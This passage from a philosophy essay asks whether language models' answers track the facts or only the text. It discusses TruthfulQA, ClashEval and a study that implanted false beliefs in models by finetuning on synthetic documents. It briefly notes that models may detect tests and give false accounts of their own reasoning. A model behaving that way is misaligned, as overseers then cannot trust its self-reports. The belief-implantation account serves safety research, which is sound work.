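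The model's belief that it is being tested would also have to be true and to track whether it is being tested. If the model took every coding problem for a test, it would sometimes be right, but its belief would no more track the fact than a weathercock rusted in one position tracks the wind. Someone who thinks tracking is enough for knowledge could check for it by turning tests into real requests, changing as little else as possible, and seeing whether the belief changes. Whether a model's ordinary answers pass such a check is a separate question. On Sellars's view, the model would also have to give a reason, such as that the company in the prompt doesn't exist. Models often give false accounts of why they said something, as Chalmers notes, so researchers would need to check the reason, which they could do by putting a real company in the prompt and seeing whether the internal state goes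 away.

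## Whether a language model's answers follow the facts or the text

Researchers can turn a test into a real request, but they can't change most of the facts that people ask a model about. They can't, for example, make Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay turn back below the summit of Everest in 1953 to see whether the model still names them as the first to reach the top. A model that has learned only from text has never perceived a mountain, so its answer can depend on the climb only through the written record.

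Nozick's conditions concern beliefs, and it is still unsettled whether models have any. But we can ask whether a model would have given the same answer if that answer had been false, and whether it would still give that answer if some small detail were different.

### Two ways for a fact to be different

"If Hillary and Tenzing had not reached the summit" can mean that they turned back and said so. Newspapers would then have reported another failed expedition, later books would name whoever got there first, and a model trained on those books would name those climbers too. The phrase can also mean that they turned back but every newspaper and book stayed the same. The model would then have had the same training and given the same answer.

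So the model's answer is sensitive if the record changes with the fact, and insensitive if the fact changes alone. For a past event, it seems right to let the record change. The climb came before the newspaper reports and caused them, so on Lewis's rule the nearest world without the climb has different newspapers. The newspapers would be the same only if there had been a hoax that nobody has exposed in seventy years.

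Facts that can stop being true are harder cases. Suppose a model's training text ends in June, and in September somebody asks it who runs a certain company. It names the right woman. If she no longer ran the company, she might have left in May, and the text would probably have mentioned it, or she might have left in August, too late for the text to include it. People leave jobs every week, so the fact could change while the training text stayed the same, even without a hoax.

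With Roush's probabilities, we can count both kinds of case instead of choosing between them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies replace their head each year, a different 100 each time. We ask the model about the people who were in charge five years ago, 500 of whom have since left. If the training text ends a month ago, it covers about 492 of these departures, so the probability that the model doesn't name someone as head, given that she has left, is about 0.98. If the text ends a year ago, it covers only 400, and the probability is 0.8. If knowledge requires a probability of at least 0.95, then as the text gets older, the model stops knowing who runs these companies, though nothing inside it has changed. This includes the 500 companies whose heads never left.

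The table shows the answers we would expect from a model in four kinds of cases. Rewording the question is a simple test of adherence because it changes a detail without changing the fact.

| The model's answer | If the fact and the record differed | If only the fact differed | If we reworded the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary and Tenzing climbed Everest first | different | the same | the same |
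| The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon | different | the same | perhaps different |
| The old head still runs the company (false since August) | correct, if she had left before June | the same, as has in fact happened | the same |
| An obscure botanist was born in 1843 (a lucky guess) | the same | the same | different |

It is a common misconception that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. People wrote this long before anyone had been there to look, so they would have written it whether or not it was true. An answer copied from them would not follow the fact even if it happened to be correct. A model that correctly answers "no" relies on other texts, such as astronauts' reports, but a leading question like "Which building can you see from the Moon?" may still draw out the popular answer. In 2021 Stephanie Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of 817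 questions that some people answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models generally did worst, because a larger model learns its text better, including the mistakes. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The botanist's birth year may appear in only one parish register and one journal. If he had been born in 1844, both would give that year, but two mentions are too few to affect the model. It would still answer 1843, because that is a plausible year for someone who published in the 1870s. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) mentions a way to catch some guesses of this kind. Researchers remove a part of the question that the answer should depend on, here the botanist's name. If the model still answers 1843, it was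 guessing.

### Knowledge at second hand

Most people who know who first climbed Everest also learned it from text, or from somebody who had. Philosophers call this knowledge by *testimony*. These people would not have noticed either if somebody else had climbed it first and the record were the same, so anyone who denies for this reason that the model knows must also deny that they know. A sailor who has been at sea for a year has the same problem as the model in the company example.

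People can usually tell whether they are remembering or guessing. Asked when the botanist was born, most of us would say we had no idea. But a model may give his birth year as fluently as it names the climbers, which makes it hard to say what its method is. If its method is answering from what it learned in training, that method also produces the guesses. Fierro and colleagues cite work suggesting that, in some models, researchers can tell the recall of a fact from a guess. We might then treat recall and guessing as two methods, much as we distinguish the grandmother's seeing her grandson from her being told about him.

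Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, holds that a person has knowledge only if she understands the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently evaluates the reliability of her sources. Models reliably pass on information whose basis people have already established, but they lack this reflective justification. Hila worries that people who rely on models will stop understanding things too.

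This standard resembles Sellars's and is demanding for children. A girl who learns from her teacher that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but has never wondered whether the teacher is reliable, would not know it by this standard. Still, the standard gives us something to test, which is whether a model treats reliable and unreliable sources differently.

### Search, tools and false documents

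Many models now search for documents before they answer. Searching helps with the company, because the model can read this morning's news, and it may help with the botanist if somebody has put the journal online. It helps less with the Great Wall if the search returns pages that repeat the myth. Searching gives the model a newer record, but the model still depends on what people wrote.

With other tools, a model's answers can follow the facts without anyone writing them down. If a model can read a thermometer in the room, its answer changes when the temperature changes. If the mercury sticks, its answer stops following the temperature, as the mother's would with her son's thermometer. A model that passes Russell's multiplication to a working calculator gives answers that vary with the numbers in the question.

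A model may also be given a document that contradicts its own correct answer. In a 2024 study called ClashEval, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had altered the answer. Models that had answered correctly without the document switched to the false answer more than 60 per cent of the time. They switched less often when the false answer was further from the truth, or when they had given their own answer a high probability.

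A model must sometimes replace its own answer with a document's, even though doing so sixty per cent of the time seems bad, especially for drug doses. Otherwise it would gain nothing from a search, and would keep naming a company's former head after the news had reported a successor. But if it always deferred to documents, it would lose a true belief whenever it was given a false document. Deferring more often helps with one of Nozick's two conditions and hurts with the other, so a model can do well on both only by telling good documents from bad ones.

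### Training a model on a false record

Researchers can also change the text a model learns from and leave the facts alone. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to make models believe 24 false claims. For each claim, a language model first helped to produce a large set of documents that took it for granted, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, one claim at a time. The claims came in four kinds:

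- events after the model's original training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries;
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane;
- obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

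The researchers tested whether a model would use a claim as well as repeat it. They trained one model on the false claim that people usually bake cakes at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. None of these requests mentioned the claim, but the baking temperature affects the answer to each. Models trained in this way generally answered in line with the false claims, though obvious falsehoods had less effect on practical tasks like the oven code.

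The researchers then told the models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, which reduced the false answers only slightly. When a second model argued against each claim for four turns, the trained models mostly kept to the claim and often defended it with details from the invented documents. A reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, also kept its implanted beliefs when the researchers had it think for longer. The implanted beliefs were again weaker when the falsehood was obvious. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing it.

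Two other methods did worse. When the researchers put the false claim in a persuasive prompt, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it in the debate. When they edited the part of the network associated with a claim, they usually changed only one of the claim's consequences.

These results are strong evidence that, on questions like baking temperatures, a model's answers follow the text. They also show a failure of adherence, because the correct temperature stayed the same but the model lost its true belief after training on documents that contradicted it. Harman's newspaper reader would have lost his true belief in the same way if he had seen the denials. However, 40,000 false documents at the end of training are a much bigger change than one day's newspapers, and a few false pages among the trillions of words in ordinary training might have no effect.

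A model's belief about gravity is better protected against false text than its belief about cakes, because so much other text depends on the inverse square law, including accounts of how the planets move. If one part of the record were changed, the rest would contradict it. But this protection comes from other text, so if physicists had made the same mistake everywhere, the model would presumably have made it too.

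*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers cannot assume a model believes a claim just because they trained it to. The model may be playing a role, or may accept the claim in one context and not in another, and researchers have to test for this as they would with any other belief. The model that both used and rejected the inverse cube law is an example. Slocum and colleagues used another language model to judge the answers and left out those it found ambiguous, so their scores may make the beliefs look more definite than they were.

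A later experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), tried to get the same effect from a prompt. The researchers trained a model on documents, each paired with a statement of the fact it assumed, so that the model would learn to treat such statements as true. This worked better than giving the statement to an ordinary model. But the belief was weaker than in 25 models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents, and it did not survive repeated challenges in conversation.

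### Which sources a model trusts

Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that learned from conflicting documents favored the claims that appeared more often. That is a reasonable rule when writers check claims for themselves, but a poor one when they copy each other, as with the Great Wall.

In 2024 Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that models can also learn to rely more on one source than another. They trained a model on statements about what certain made-up names stood for, and put one of two meaningless tags in front of each statement. Only the statements with one of the tags agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text. They then trained the model on new statements with the same tags, but without any related questions and answers. The model made more use of the new statements that had the reliable tag.

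This meets Hila's second requirement, apart from the reflection. The model responded to a source's record of being right, and it carried this over to statements it could not check. However, "right" here meant agreeing with other text, so the model would have relied on a source that repeated a popular mistake and might have stopped relying on one that corrected it. Models also don't seem to be affected much by whether a document looks trustworthy, since it made little difference when Slocum and colleagues varied how credible their false documents appeared.

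### Asking the same thing in other words

Rewording a question is the easiest of these tests to run, because it doesn't require changing the facts or the training. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues wrote 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. They had models fill in the missing word and counted how often two patterns with the same meaning got the same answer. For the most consistent model, the answers matched only about 61 per cent of the time. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but gives Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called".

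These were small models from before 2021, and newer ones may not be as bad. A changed answer also doesn't always show that the model lacks the knowledge. Millière and Buckner stress the distinction between *competence*, what a system can do, and *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. An odd sentence can confuse someone who knows what the capital of Germany is. Consistency doesn't show knowledge either. A model that answered "Hamburg" every time would score 100 per cent for consistency, and even a consistent true answer may be like that of Damien in the satanic cult, who would always have said 666.

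In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein call this kind of instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may produce a different agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but not always say what it believes.

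Neither reply helps much with adherence. If each conversation is a new agent, the agent that says "Berlin" never loses its belief, but only because we no longer count the agent that says "Hamburg". If the answers don't express the model's beliefs, we can't use them to find out whether those beliefs are stable, and have to look at the model's internal states instead. The reply about pleasing the user is more plausible for opinions than for capitals, since it is hard to see why a user would want to hear "Hamburg".

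### Parrots, octopuses and libraries

Some people think it is a mistake to ask what models know. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to avoid it. Hicks and his coauthors think a model is indifferent to truth even when it gets things right, because its purpose is to produce text that looks human.

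That may be a good reason not to trust a model, but it doesn't settle whether its answers follow the facts, since a thermometer's readings follow the temperature without the thermometer caring about it. Millière and Buckner also describe a "redescription fallacy", which is to conclude that a model does nothing but predict words because it was trained to predict the next word. This ignores later training for other purposes and confuses what shaped a system with what it can do. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the charge that models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat statistical patterns, partly by pointing out that some grasp of physics helps in predicting the text of a physics textbook.

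Goldstein and Levinstein also answer the objection that words mean nothing to a model that has never seen the things the words refer to. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model's states. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a very clever octopus listens in on the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever having seen the islands. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller say that the octopus could not understand the message. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that if the octopus can predict what the islanders will say about the catapult, it carries information about the catapult, and that a clever enough octopus might work out what sort of thing would lead people to send such messages. They leave open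 whether the octopus represents the catapult.

They conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, and so whether models know anything on Nozick's account. They reject one argument that models lack beliefs. It starts from Grace Helton's view that nobody believes something unless they could give it up in the face of strong evidence, and claims that a model can't change its mind because its weights don't change after training. But a model can change its answer when somebody puts new evidence in the conversation. It forgets the evidence afterwards, but people often forget evidence too.

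The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares models to libraries. A library contains information about Everest, and would have contained different information if the climb had failed, but nobody thinks a library knows who climbed it. The comparison explains how an answer can follow the facts without anybody knowing them. It fits a model that recalls a sentence better than one that applies what it has learned. In the cake experiment, no document needed to contain the code for that particular oven, and a library with a false cookery book doesn't write code to match it. In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised the related difficulty that a model can make up a new name for a new thing. A library's words get their meaning from the people who wrote them, but no earlier writer gave this name a meaning. If the name refers to anything, that suggests the model is more like a speaker than a library.

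### What philosophers and computer scientists think

Fierro and colleagues asked 105 people what knowledge is and whether language models have any. About 53 called themselves philosophers and 38 computer scientists. The respondents rated five definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreeing and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

| | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
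| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge is basic and has no analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Knowledge is true belief reached through intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge is belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |
| Language models know things now | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
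| Language models could know things in theory | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The groups were so small that the 11 per cent of philosophers who said that models currently know things amount to about six people. The wording may also have affected the results. Fierro and colleagues suspect that the word "useful" put some people off the definition about predictions.

They also show that the definitions can give different results for the same model. According to Llama-3-8B's answers, platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but mammals don't lay eggs. On their strict version of true belief, which requires someone to believe everything that follows from a belief and nothing that conflicts with it, the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this on the version about predictions, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right nearly all the time. It also knows it on their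 version of justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. The strict version is too demanding. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so on this definition people know very little. Plenty of people would say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't, and still know what a platypus is.

None of the five definitions is a tracking account. The one about intellectual virtue comes closest because it excludes people who are right by accident, but it concerns how someone reached a belief, not what they would have believed if it had been false. The paper mistakenly cites Nozick as its source for justified true belief, though none of his four conditions mentions justification. A footnote describes Gettier as challenging Nozick's definition in 1963, eighteen years before Nozick published *Philosophical Explanations*.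 So we can't learn from the survey how many respondents think that knowledge is belief that follows the fact, or whether they would say that a model's answers follow the facts.
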